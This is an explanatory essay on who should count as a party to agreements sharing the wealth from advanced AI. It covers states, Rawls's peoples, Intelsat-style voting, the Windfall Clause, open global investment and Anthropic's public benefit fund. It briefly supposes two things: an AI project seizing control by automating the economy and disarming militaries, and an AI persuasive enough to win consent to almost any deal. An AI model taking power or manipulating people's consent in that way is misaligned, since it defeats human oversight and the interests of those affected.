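# Who counts as a party to a settlement over the gains from advanced AI

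## What a settlement over AI gains is, and what it means to be a party

A settlement over AI gains is an agreement, in one document or several, that sets who receives what share of the wealth from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and is meant to last. "Advanced" here means systems that can do nearly all the work people now do, including research. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) assumed such systems would exist and asked what would follow. Economic growth would speed up, plausibly by several orders of magnitude. Income might also shift from wages, which most people earn, to capital, which few people own much of, and in some scenarios whoever built the first such system could end up controlling everything. They thought that outcome would be more likely than in ordinary times, but did not predict it.

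A settlement could pay people in cash, company shares, public services or computing power. Before anyone can argue about those terms, someone has to decide who the parties are. A party is someone whose consent the settlement requires and whose gain or loss counts separately in judging it. Writing that "everyone" should gain does not identify the parties.

### Drexler's argument from abundance

Eric Drexler, an engineer and early theorist of nanotechnology, gave one reason to think that a settlement could suit all sides. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk given in London, Drexler (2018) started from the familiar point that dividing a fixed stock is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Ordinary growth does little to change this, because even a 50 per cent increase takes longer than most decision-makers plan for. Drexler asked how the motive for fighting changes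 when they can foresee a thousandfold increase.

Suppose two actors, A and B, each hold half of a stock of 1. Drexler values holdings by their logarithm, so every doubling adds the same value. Moving from $100,000 to $200,000 counts as much as moving from $100 million to $200 million. Drexler drew the result as curves, but it can also be calculated. An actor's gain is log₂(new holding ÷ 0.5), which is the number of doublings since the start.

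| Total resources | A's gain from an even split | A's gain from taking 90% | B's change when left with 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fixed) | 0 | +0.8 | −2.3 |
| 1.5 | +0.6 | +1.4 | −1.7 |
| 1,000 | +10.0 | +10.8 | +7.6 |

If A and B start with equal shares of a fixed total, A can gain only by taking from B, and B loses four fifths of its holding if A takes 90 per cent. If the total grows by 50 per cent and A takes 90 per cent, B still ends up worse off than at the start. If the total grows a thousandfold, B ends up far better off even with a tenth of it. An even split would then give A about 92 per cent of the benefit it would get from a 90 per cent share, assuming each doubling of resources is equally valuable.

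However, the difference between A's two options in the table is 0.8 in every row. Drexler (2024), in a written version of *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, concedes this in a footnote and bases the argument on how things look from the starting position. Someone who lives on $100,000 a year would care a lot about doubling it, but much less about whether a windfall was $100 million or $200 million. This psychological claim is plausible, but Drexler supports it by appealing to what most people would feel, without an experiment.

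The 2018 talk also argues that greed is risky. Suppose that A tries to take 90 per cent, and that failure would leave A with the original half and none of the growth. If resources grow a thousandfold, A does better to accept an even split when the chance of failure is above about 8 per cent (1 − 9.97/10.81). If they grow by only half, the threshold is 59 per cent, so a fairly reckless attempt can still be worth making. Both thresholds fall if failure means war and leaves A below the starting point. This argument seems stronger than the first, because it follows from logarithmic utility without the psychology.

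Both halves depend on the expansion being a single decision. Seventeen successive expansions of 50 per cent also multiply resources about a thousandfold, but if A loses only one step's growth when a grab fails, A faces the 59 per cent threshold at every step. Drexler states this condition openly. It matters because company valuations, budgets and tax bills are set year by year, and an actor who looks only at the next year is in the situation shown in the second row of the table. The argument therefore works best when people make the agreement early and consider the whole expansion.

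Drexler also acknowledges that some people want rank or power over others, which more resources for all will not supply. Wealth does not make a rival harmless, either. Drexler's later retrospective, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, states that "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." Actors would still need defences that work and ways to check that nobody is preparing to strike.

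It is still unclear who A and B are. In the 2024 essay they may be "individuals, corporations, or nation-states", and the proposed outcome makes "(almost) everyone" better off. In the 2018 talk, Drexler wanted policies acceptable to the US military, the Communist Party of China and billionaires that would also make the rural poor well-off. These are different kinds of actors, and they overlap. A poor farmer in Gansu, for example, lives under the Communist Party, and the talk leaves open whether the Party's acceptance would count as the farmer's. "(Almost) everyone" could also leave out many people. If it excluded one per cent of the people now alive, that would be more than 80 million.

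Large gains make this gap more serious. After a thousandfold expansion, an actor that received one thousandth of the total would still hold twice what it began with. Bostrom and colleagues similarly suggest that it might hardly matter whether an extremely rich state gives away 0.1, 1 or 10 per cent of its income, so long as it gives something. They calculate that 5 per cent of world output could pay every person $40,000 a year once the economy had grown some 50 to 75 times. Abundance therefore makes the size of each party's share matter less, but it does not lower the stakes for people who are not parties at all, and who may lose their wages to the same machines.

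### Pareto improvement and baseline

Drexler's "Paretotopian" refers to the economist's term Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and no party worse off. Each party's gain or loss is measured against a baseline. Drexler uses the current state of the world, but the baseline could also be the world that would come about with no settlement. The choice can change whether a party counts as better or worse off. If a firm worth 1 today would be worth 100 in ten years, a settlement that takes half of that leaves it with 50, which is 49 more than it has today but 50 less than it would have had without the settlement.

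Identifying a Pareto improvement or a baseline requires a list of the parties. Suppose two governments strike a deal that makes both countries richer, but call-centre workers in one of them lose their livelihoods. The deal is a Pareto improvement if the parties are the two states, but not if they are the countries' residents. The baseline also depends on who the parties are, because a state's starting point is its national income and a worker's is their pay.

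Economists also use a weaker test, which a change passes if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they do not. A settlement is one way to ensure that the losers are compensated, and doing so involves people other than the parties.

### Party, recipient, representative and payer

Arguments about AI wealth often confuse four roles. A party, as defined above, consents to the settlement and has its gain or loss counted. A recipient gets money or services under the settlement, whether or not anyone asked for their consent. A representative consents on behalf of others, as a government does for its citizens or a trustee for the unborn. A payer gives up shares or profits, or pays taxes, to fund the settlement. One person can hold several of these roles at once, and a proposal may be generous to recipients without making them parties.

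Treaty law distinguishes parties from recipients and payers, although only for states. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), a party is a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. A treaty can also give rights to a state outside it, and the law presumes that the outside state assents unless there is some sign to the contrary, so a state can become a recipient by staying silent. A treaty can impose duties on an outside state, such as a duty to pay, only if that state accepts them expressly and in writing.

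The rules on representatives are less protective. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit their countries without showing proof of authority. If an envoy ignores a specific limit on what they may sign, the signature still binds the state, unless the other negotiating states were notified of the limit beforehand. A settlement over AI gains can therefore stand even if a representative consented to terms that the people represented did not want.

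Within one country, the payer's position can be much weaker, because a legislature may tax a firm that objects. *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* (Zuckerman, 2026) describes a bill that the US senator Bernie Sanders proposed in June 2026, under which AI companies would pay a 50 per cent levy in shares. The shares would go into a public wealth fund, which holds assets for a population and can pay out the returns. According to *AI夺走工作前，七套分蛋糕方案已开跑* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), the fund would distribute 5 per cent of its value to Americans each year. The companies would be payers whether or not they agreed, and the recipients would be Americans, with Congress representing them.

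In October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic announced a very different arrangement, a plan to put 5 per cent of its shares into a public benefit fund that it would wholly own. 凤凰网 reports that the plan still needs the approval of shareholders. They are the payers, so the plan requires their consent but not that of the people the fund is supposed to help. Members of the public would be recipients under both schemes, but only the bill gives them even a representative.

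### A claim to benefit and a claim to a say

A claim to benefit is a claim to receive part of the gains, while a claim to a say is a claim to help decide how they are shared. A person can have one without the other. For example, a grandmother puts a house in trust for her grandchildren and names their aunt as trustee. The grandchildren get the rent, but the aunt, who gets none of it, decides whether to sell the house. If the grandchildren grow up and want a vote on the sale, giving them more money would not satisfy their claim to a say.

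Some writers on AI wealth want to separate income from control. *分配成为决定AI社会走向的关键* (2026), a commentary by researchers at the Pangoal think tank in the Chinese business newspaper Yicai (第一财经), describes a scheme in which outstanding entrepreneurs keep their decision rights while most of the returns go to the public, for instance by capping personal income and sending the excess to a public fund. The scheme is attractive because it is efficient to let good decision-makers keep deciding. But the commentary also counts the right to be heard among the losses that money can hardly make up for, and it calls for people whose lives AI has upended to rejoin the process that decides their fate. A scheme that separates income from control would have to give them that say somewhere other than in the firms.

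Jacobs and Imas, two economists at Google DeepMind, also treat these as separate questions. In *Economic Policy for AGI* (2026), they evaluate eleven policies for an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI). They judge "welfare and resilience" separately from "agency and democratic empowerment", so a policy could do well on the first and badly on the second.

Bostrom and colleagues make a similar distinction between outcomes and process, and their best-known example concerns outcomes. A girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI would bear her share of the risk if someone built a superintelligent machine, so fairness requires that she also get a share of the benefit if things go well. This argument alone does not entitle her to a vote on whether to build the machine or how large her share should be.

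They also raise a problem with relying on consent. An AI system might become so persuasive that it could get almost any person or group to accept almost any deal, so a signature would be poor evidence that the signatory had gained. They tentatively propose treating consent as valid only if the person had a qualified AI adviser or an AI guardian approved the transaction. If they are right, someone who cannot get good advice may benefit little from being a party.

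### The five candidate answers

As of December 2026, there are many proposals for sharing AI gains but no general settlement. 凤凰网 counted seven competing schemes in October, including cash payments, free computing power and wage insurance. Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, classifies the main plans for universal redistribution. There are five main answers to the question of whose agreement a settlement would need.

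- States: governments agree with one another, each on behalf of its own population.
- AI firms and their owners: companies build the technology and outsiders join by buying shares, as in the "open global investment" model of Bostrom (2025).
- Individuals: each person counts separately, whether within one country or across the world.
- Humanity as a whole: the gains belong to a single common owner, and some institution acts for it.
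- Future generations, and perhaps AI systems: claimants with interests at stake for whom, at least at present, someone else would have to consent.

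## States as the parties

The practical case for treating states as the parties is that governments can enforce a settlement. A government makes law for everyone in its territory, collects taxes there and sends police to enforce both. These powers allow it to promise other governments that the firms and people under it will comply with the settlement. It can also retaliate when another government breaks a promise.

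*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, lists what other countries could threaten if the United States tried to build AGI alone. They could threaten to withhold chips and the machines that make them, supply China instead, close their markets to American AI products or forbid their citizens to work on American projects. Forethought concedes that many of these threats seem unlikely today, but expects governments to behave differently once they believe AGI is close.

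A deal that a capable state rejects may not last. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) points out that almost every state has joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, yet India, Pakistan and Israel built weapons outside it, and North Korea withdrew and continued its programme. A tax on AI profits could run into a similar problem. If twenty governments agree to a 30 per cent tax for a common fund, and a twenty-first with plenty of electricity and data centres declines, firms can move their profits there, and the twenty will come under pressure to cut their own rate.

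This argument covers only states strong enough to spoil a deal. If Malawi refused to sign, for example, the tax would work just as well.

### Rawls's peoples

The American philosopher John Rawls rejected states as the parties for a reason that applies to weak countries too. International law traditionally let a state treat its own population much as it liked, and Rawls thought this was wrong. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), the parties are instead "peoples". A people has a common government, enough fellow feeling to want one, and a shared idea of justice. Among liberal peoples, the government answers to the voters and does not take its direction from concentrated private wealth. Rawls also admits "decent" peoples, which need not be democracies but do respect basic human rights and consult every group in society. Some existing states meet neither standard.

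Rawls uses a thought experiment called the original position to find fair terms. Each people has a representative who negotiates without knowing the people's territory, population, strength, natural resources or level of development. A representative who might speak for either Chad or the United States has little reason to favour countries with large AI firms. Rawls argues that the representatives would agree on eight principles, mostly familiar from international law. The third is that peoples are equal and "are parties to the agreements that bind them".

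The representatives would also refuse to let a benefit to another people outweigh a hardship to their own. That comes close to requiring a Pareto improvement, with peoples as the parties. However, equal standing does not entitle peoples to equal payments. Rawls expects larger peoples to contribute more to joint organisations and to receive proportionately more from them, so a settlement based on his view could pay the most to the countries that contributed the most.

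Rawls makes each people responsible for its own territory and institutions. His reasoning resembles a common argument for property, that an asset tends to deteriorate unless a definite agent is responsible for maintaining it and bears the loss from neglect. Borders can therefore be useful even if they are accidents of history. Rawls also believed that "the crucial element in how a country fares is its political culture" (quoted in the Mises Review) and that natural resources matter less. He holds that richer peoples owe assistance to societies whose circumstances prevent them from sustaining decent institutions, but only until those societies can manage their own affairs. After that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, he places no further requirements on how wealth is spread between countries.

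On Rawls's account, a well-governed country that lost its export industries to foreign AI systems would have no claim to assistance unless its institutions began to fail. His view that a country's wealth depends mainly on its political culture also looks less secure if national income comes to depend on chips and models that only a few countries own. Cosmopolitan critics such as Thomas Pogge and Beitz (2000), in *Rawls's Law of Peoples*, start from individuals rather than peoples and argue for more than Rawls's duty of assistance.

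### Which states the recent proposals choose

Which states a proposal includes depends partly on the motive for sharing. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025) distinguishes three motives. The first is to speed up growth in low- and middle-income countries. The second is to give those countries enough computing power, data and skill to shape AI for themselves rather than depend on foreign systems. The third is geopolitical. The countries that host the leading AI companies, mainly the United States and China, can use benefits to win partners for their export controls or safety rules.

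A donor with the first motive would start with the poorest countries, while one with the third might prefer a rich country that has data centres or makes chip equipment. The motives can also conflict. Dennis and colleagues warn that a powerful state could use benefits to push a weaker one into policies against its interests. They note that this defeats the purpose for a donor who cares about self-determination but may be what a geopolitical donor wants.

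Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute select states by their power over AI development. Their draft treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence and does not divide its gains, but it is unusually specific about who decides. They estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused without global enforcement, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join eventually, but they put only the United States and China on the treaty's Executive Council at the start.

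The Council can amend the treaty whenever its members all agree. Other signatories may recommend amendments, which the Council "is not obligated to adopt". The draft calls all signatories parties, but in the sense used here most would be parties only on the day they joined, because the Council could later change the terms without their consent. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still face sabotage or military strikes if it went on to develop superintelligence.

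Scher and colleagues justify this by arguing that an agreement can adapt faster if fewer parties have to approve each change. That is a good reason when the Council needs to lower a limit on AI training before someone exceeds it. The argument is weaker for dividing money, because the other signatories would have reason to fear that two governments could quickly change everyone's share.

*Sharing the AI Windfall*, an essay on US strategy, considers what the United States might offer other countries in return for joining an agreement. It distinguishes benefit sharing, which leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly unchanged, from power sharing, which changes it. Cash aid and monitored access to an AI model would normally count as benefit sharing, while control rights over the most advanced models would count as power sharing. The distinction is blurry, according to the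 essay, because a very large payment that the giver cannot take back also makes the receiver more powerful.

The distinction between benefits and power matters most for a state that has to give something up. If the United States wanted China to stop developing its most advanced AI, China might accept the promised benefits and then find that the United States, now far ahead, had no reason to keep providing them. The essay suggests that China might even attack American data centres to prevent this. An offer of power could be more convincing, since China would then hold something of its own if the United States broke its word. "Seats at the table" could count as either benefits or power. The United States would give up little by offering a place on an ethics working group, but a vote on whether to release a model would make the other state much more like a party.

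### Intelsat as a model

Governments have already built a commercially important technology together on openly unequal terms. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in 1964 to own and run a global network of communications satellites. Members invested capital and paid for what they used, and in exchange they received satellite service, a return on their investment and access to the technology.

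Votes depended on use, which the founders first estimated from international telephone traffic. The measure also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, so calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the American share. The United States started with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and a cap on new members' votes kept its share from falling below 50.5 per cent.

Even so, it could not decide everything alone. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed another 12.5 per cent of the votes, so it needed the support of at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including those on budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 per cent if the members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5 per cent, so Europe could delay such a decision but not block it for ever. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

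The American government kept the United Nations and developing countries out of the founding talks. It feared that the Soviet Union would use the UN to cause delay, and it expected developing countries to demand one vote per nation. To get favourable terms for itself at the start, it promised the other founders that they could renegotiate later. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40 per cent, however much the country used the system, and gave every member one vote in a new assembly.

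Forethought's 2026 note adapts this structure to a joint AGI project. The founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which supply essential parts of the chip industry. Votes would follow equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent, and the other eight founders would share 15 per cent. Later members could buy 23 per cent, though companies that bought shares would get no votes. The last 10 per cent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that had not trained very large models without permission or attacked a member.

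The United States could therefore settle ordinary questions by itself. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Allies could block these decisions but could not outvote the United States.

Forethought observes that the United States needed little foreign technology to build satellites, but for AI it depends on Taiwan for advanced chips and on the Netherlands for the machines that make them. Its allies might therefore hold out for better terms than they got in 1964. Sharing the technology itself is also riskier with AGI than with satellites because of AGI's military uses.

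### Three ways of counting states

If the 193 members of the United Nations had equal votes, each would hold about 0.5 per cent of the total. Small states would gain the most. Tuvalu, with some 10,000 people, would have the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Poor countries would also gain as a group because there are many of them. This rule fits Rawls's idea of equal peoples best, but the most powerful states have the least reason to accept it. The American government avoided the UN in the 1960s partly because of this rule, although even Intelsat needed radio frequencies from an international body in which each nation had one vote.

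Weighting votes by power favours the countries with the most money, chips or customers. In Forethought's plan, the United States would have 52 per cent of the equity with about 4 per cent of the world's population. This rule gives the states most able to wreck the agreement a reason to stay in it. But somebody has to choose the measure of power, and that choice can matter a great deal, as the Hawaiian telephone calls showed. A government with many AI users but few data centres would want to weight votes by use, while one with the opposite mix would want to weight them by computing capacity.

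Weighting votes by population would give India and China about 17 per cent each. This rule is less democratic than it looks, because the votes would still belong to governments, and a government that never holds a free election would get as much weight per resident as one that does. People in small countries would have very little influence, even if the project affected them badly.

A settlement can use different rules for votes and money. Forethought would divide half of its 10 per cent reserve equally among countries and the other half by population, while leaving most of the votes with the United States.

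### Where state consent falls short

A government can sign a settlement, collect its country's share and keep it for the ruling family or the army. For Rawls, such a regime does not represent a people in the required sense, and sovereignty gives it no right to treat its population as it likes. That is a sound moral answer, but it puts his argument for states in conflict with the practical one. The practical argument requires the consent of every government that could wreck the deal, including brutal ones, while his gives equal standing only to governments that answer to their people or at least consult them. A settlement that followed Rawls strictly might exclude a government whose cooperation it needed.

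Other defenders try to work around the government. *Sharing the AI Windfall* suggests that the United States could pay foreign citizens directly. Forethought wants an AGI project to consider sharing benefits among different groups within each member state, so that the government does not dominate everyone else. Direct payment would probably help, since it is harder to take money from millions of accounts than from one treasury. But a government can still tax or block the payments, and citizens would receive money without becoming parties to the settlement.

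Stateless people have no government to sign for them. Rawls's theory begins with a closed society that people enter only by birth and leave only by death, which leaves little room for someone whose country of birth refuses them citizenship. Rawls comes closest to addressing their situation by requiring peoples to honour human rights, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains protect everyone within a territory. A stateless family could therefore claim subsistence and security from the country where it lives, but not a share of the AI windfall or a say in the terms. Weighting by population could make matters worse, because if the count included all residents, the family would increase the payment to a government that does not recognise them as citizens.

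Taiwan presents a related problem because it has a working government that many states do not recognise. It makes most of the world's AI chips, so the practical argument would make it one of the first parties to include. Yet Forethought leaves it out of the founding group to make China more likely to join, while including the Netherlands for its place in the same supply chain. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound by their treaty and accept inspections without joining, much as it already does with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. This is practical, but Taiwan would have a party's duties without the right to refuse later changes.

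Most countries would face a milder version of this treatment. Under Forethought's plan, a country in good standing that did not join would receive some profits and could buy access to AI models, but only members would have influence over decisions. Forethought calls the founding group "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but argues that a small group may be the only feasible alternative to one country deciding everything, and that outsiders could join later. Dennis and colleagues, by contrast, want poorer countries represented now, in decisions about AI governance in general as well as in talks about benefits.

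The feasibility defence is strongest if the first agreement is temporary. Intelsat offers some support for expecting that, since the American vote fell from 60.1 per cent to no more than 40. But everyone at those talks expected the American lead in technology to shrink, so the Europeans had reason to think they could bargain harder later. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its lead in AI is growing. Its 2026 plan promises permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. By then, the countries in good standing would have spent years without training frontier models and would have less to bargain with than when they agreed to wait.

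## AI firms and their owners as the parties

Private companies own most of today's advanced AI models. Under current law, the profits belong to those companies and, through them, to their shareholders. If firms and their owners are the parties, a settlement needs their consent, and everyone else gets a share of the gains by dealing with them.

### The case for the firms

The legal scholar Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, argues that AI is moving economic and, increasingly, political power from governments to companies. By 2022, companies were releasing all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University's AI Index tracked. In 2021, the US government gave academics $1.5 billion for AI research outside defence, and Google spent as much on its DeepMind laboratory. Any gains a government wants to share will therefore probably come from systems that a company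 built and still runs.

The firms' power could also grow. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a scenario in which the first project to build superintelligent AI quickly automates almost the whole economy and disarms every other military. The project might then hand power back, for example by publishing its models, but only if it chose to. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. If it is even somewhat likely, outsiders have good reason to get promises from the firms now, while the firms still need customers, investors and permits.

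Defenders of the firms can also point to the risk that investors took. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised $141 billion by the time it filed to sell shares to the public. Its investors could have lost that money, so it seems fair that they should gain if the company succeeds. This gives them a claim to be parties, but not the only ones, because other people contributed too. Chesterman notes that the kind of model behind ChatGPT began in publicly funded universities, and *Democratising AI* (2023) adds that the training data took centuries of human effort to produce. Some of the people who wrote that data, including those who sued Anthropic over pirated books, had to go to court to be paid.

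A better argument for treating AI firms as parties is that they can act quickly. A company's board can pledge part of its profits this month, whereas Intelsat's members took until 1973 to replace their temporary agreements of 1964. A company can also promise money to people in any country, which a national tax system seldom does.

A firm owns its gains only as long as some government protects its property. A legislature could tax the firm heavily or nationalise it. The firm's consent to a settlement is essential only if the government has decided not to do either, or no longer can.

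### How everyone else would share

Customers gain when an AI product is worth more to them than it costs. A translation agency that pays $1,000 for a system that does $5,000 worth of work is $4,000 better off. If several companies sell such systems, competition lowers the price and customers keep most of the gain, but a monopolist could charge nearly $5,000. Customers have some power over the price because they can refuse to buy, but people who have lost their income to automation don't have this power because they can't afford to buy in the first place.

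Investors receive dividends, or sell their shares for more than they paid. Governments can tax the profits of companies based in their territory, and the dividends and capital gains of residents who own shares elsewhere. Some proposals would have a national fund take company stock instead of cash. A country with no AI company and few shareholders would collect little from these taxes, so its people would depend more on firms choosing to give them something.

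### The Windfall Clause

The idea of a binding promise to give comes mainly from *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019). An AI company would commit in advance to donate part of any profits so large that it could not earn them without an economically transformative breakthrough in AI. The rate rises with profit, as in an income tax. The brackets are set as shares of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, so they grow as the economy does.

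O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a firm that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion, both in 2010 dollars. The sum works like this:

| Profit as a share of world output | Rate | Part of the $5 trillion in this bracket | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
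| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |

The firm would owe $488 billion, a little under 10 per cent of its profit. Since the top rate is 50 per cent, the firm would keep at least half of each extra dollar and so still have a reason to earn it.

The promise costs little if the firm makes it while a windfall is unlikely. O'Keefe and colleagues suppose that a firm in 2019 had a 1 per cent chance of a windfall, discount future payments by 10 per cent a year, and put the expected cost at $649 million. Their assumptions give about $1 billion, but this does not change the point. By comparison, the drug company Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave $447 million that year.

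The low expected cost also matters legally. American directors must act in their company's interest, but courts judge a gift by what the directors could know when they made it. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to stock options that Facebook granted Mark Zuckerberg in 2005. The options eventually brought in more than $5.3 billion, but the grant was reasonable at the time because the whole company had been valued at $100 million earlier that year. By the same reasoning, the clause becomes more expensive and harder to defend as a windfall gets closer. A leading AI company would have more trouble calling a windfall remote in 2026 than in 2019.

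The proposal leaves open who would hand out the money. O'Keefe and colleagues want the distributors to be effective and accountable, to seem fair to the public, and to respect developers' interests enough that firms will sign, but they do not list the recipients' consent as a criterion.

No leading AI company appears to have signed a windfall clause. The EA Forum's *Windfall clause* entry lists several years of debate about the idea, including a 2023 post on whether one version could worsen the race between AI companies. The idea also led to plans for a Windfall Trust, which would hold the money on behalf of all humanity.

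The AI safety researcher Jan Leike raised an early objection in *Jan Leike on the windfall clause* (2020). He argues that a firm making $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees to escape the clause for that year alone. That figure seems to assume a clause that takes everything above $1 trillion. Under the brackets in the table, with world output at $268 trillion, the firm would owe about $1.7 trillion. It would have no reason to spend more than that on lawyers, but that is still far more than anyone could spend on making it pay. O'Keefe and colleagues share the worry. They think that careful drafting and monitoring could close some loopholes, but that the clause alone could not stop a firm determined to break its commitment.

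### Open Global Investment

The philosopher Nick Bostrom would let outsiders become owners. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes a model in which one or more companies develop AGI under government rules and sell shares to people and institutions around the world. Foreign governments, including rivals of the host country, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 per cent per country.

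The shares could come in several classes with different voting rights. In Bostrom's illustration, Class A shares carry one vote each, Class B ten and Class C a thousand. Anyone in the world might be able to buy Class A shares, while Class B and C shares might go only to citizens of countries that accept a framework for responsible AI, with some Class C shares set aside for founders. If every share paid the same dividend, a founder with one Class C share would earn the same as a schoolteacher with one Class A share, but could outvote 999 such schoolteachers.

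The host government would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares, though it could still forbid unsafe products. Bostrom suggests several ways to make the promise believable. The company could spread its data centres across many countries, so that no government could seize them all. It could also give a group of countries cryptographic keys, so that any two thirds of them could halt the data centres together but no country could do so alone.

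The main argument for the model is that owners have a reason to protect what they own. A rival government whose pension fund held 5 per cent of the company would lose money by sabotaging it. Shareholders can also rely on company law, which courts already know how to apply, whereas a new international body would have to build its authority during a crisis. Bostrom calls the model "basically the status quo" and does not claim to be strongly convinced of it.

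Bostrom also argues that the model would be fairer than an AGI project owned by the US government, which would exclude the 95.8 per cent of people who live elsewhere. The comparison uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and close to 1 when one person owns everything. Bostrom estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership worldwide, and at 0.96 for a project in which every American had an equal stake and nobody else had any. The difference is modest. The world would have a coefficient of 0.90 if a tenth of its people owned everything in equal shares.

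Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence. He replies that most realistic alternatives might give them even less, and that governments, charities or religious organisations could buy shares for them. This is a fair reply to someone who prefers nationalisation, but a weaker one to a person whose government has no money to invest or invests it for the benefit of the ruling family.

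An owner's gain also depends on when they acquired their shares. A share price already includes the gains investors expect, so someone who buys after the market begins to expect a windfall pays for much of it in advance. The largest gains go to those who owned shares before then, usually founders, employees and early investors.

Protecting shareholders also conflicts with helping everyone else. Bostrom counts ordinary taxes as one way the gains would reach people who own no shares. But the government would have promised not to impose a special tax, even if AI profits grew so large that ordinary taxes looked inadequate. That promise would protect shareholders partly at the expense of non-shareholders, who would be bound by it without having been asked.

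Even a shareholder may not be a full party. Small shareholders choose to buy their shares and can sell them if the company changes course, but they cannot block the change. Many people would own their shares through a pension or index fund, and the fund's manager would usually cast their votes. According to Bostrom, three asset managers already control about a quarter of the votes in America's 500 largest listed companies.

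### The Anthropic Public Benefit Fund

Anthropic's plan for a public benefit fund is an example of a voluntary commitment. *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund would start with a 5 per cent stake in the company, and the board could add another 2 per cent of the company's shares for every 50 per cent rise in its value above a set baseline. The money might go to established charities or to "direct distributions to specific populations", and the company gives workers harmed by AI as an example.

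The formula is ambiguous. If each 50 per cent rise builds on the one before, a company that grew tenfold would pass five steps, and the fund could hold 15 per cent. If each step is instead half the original baseline, the same growth would mean eighteen steps and 41 per cent. Anthropic presumably means the first, because under the second the fund would own the whole company at about 25 times the baseline. Under the first reading, a thousandfold rise could bring the fund to 39 per cent. But the board can decline any increase, so only the first 5 per cent is a commitment.

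EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reported on 21 October that Anthropic had named no recipients, overseer or payment schedule for its proposed public benefit fund, and had not disclosed the baseline. The company promised more detail in the coming months. Five days later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026), the plan still needed stockholders' approval and the recipients were undecided. It is unclear whether stockholders have voted since.

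Anthropic says it chose to make the fund a limited liability company rather than a charity because that form allows different kinds of giving. But Anthropic would own the fund, and the fund would own the shares, so the public would have nothing until the fund paid out. Such companies disclose less than charitable foundations, and Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, said that payments outside ordinary charity could make the public benefit harder to judge.

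The fund is part of a larger set of pledges. Anthropic's seven co-founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and the company matches shares that employees pledge to donate. About half of the employees take part, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). Anthropic says that roughly 20 per cent of its shares would go to the public good through these pledges and the fund combined.

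The founders could donate all their shares but one and still keep control. Fortune's October 2026 article on the company's share structure describes that one share, which the co-founders hold through a company of their own and which carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on almost everything except the election of most directors. If stockholders had voted on the fund after the company went public, the founders could probably have approved it by themselves.

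A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trustees as five people with no financial stake in the company, whose job is to help keep it to its mission of benefiting humanity. The trustees come closest to representing the public, but the public did not choose them and cannot dismiss them. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust.

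Anthropic sold shares to the public in November at $83 each. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, reports that the company expected to keep about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale alongside it. Google, which also supplies the company with computing power, bought about $10 billion of stock. Ordinary investors can now own part of the company, roughly as Bostrom proposed, but they have almost no control over it. For someone living on $3 a day, one share at the offer price would have cost about four weeks' income.

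### A gift and an enforceable share

Suppose Anthropic's fund decides to help translators who have lost their work, and offers $5,000 each to those in the United States. An American translator can turn the money down, but cannot hold out for $10,000. A translator in Manila cannot object to being left out. If the fund later spends the money on medical research instead, neither translator has a claim to enforce, because the company promised them nothing.

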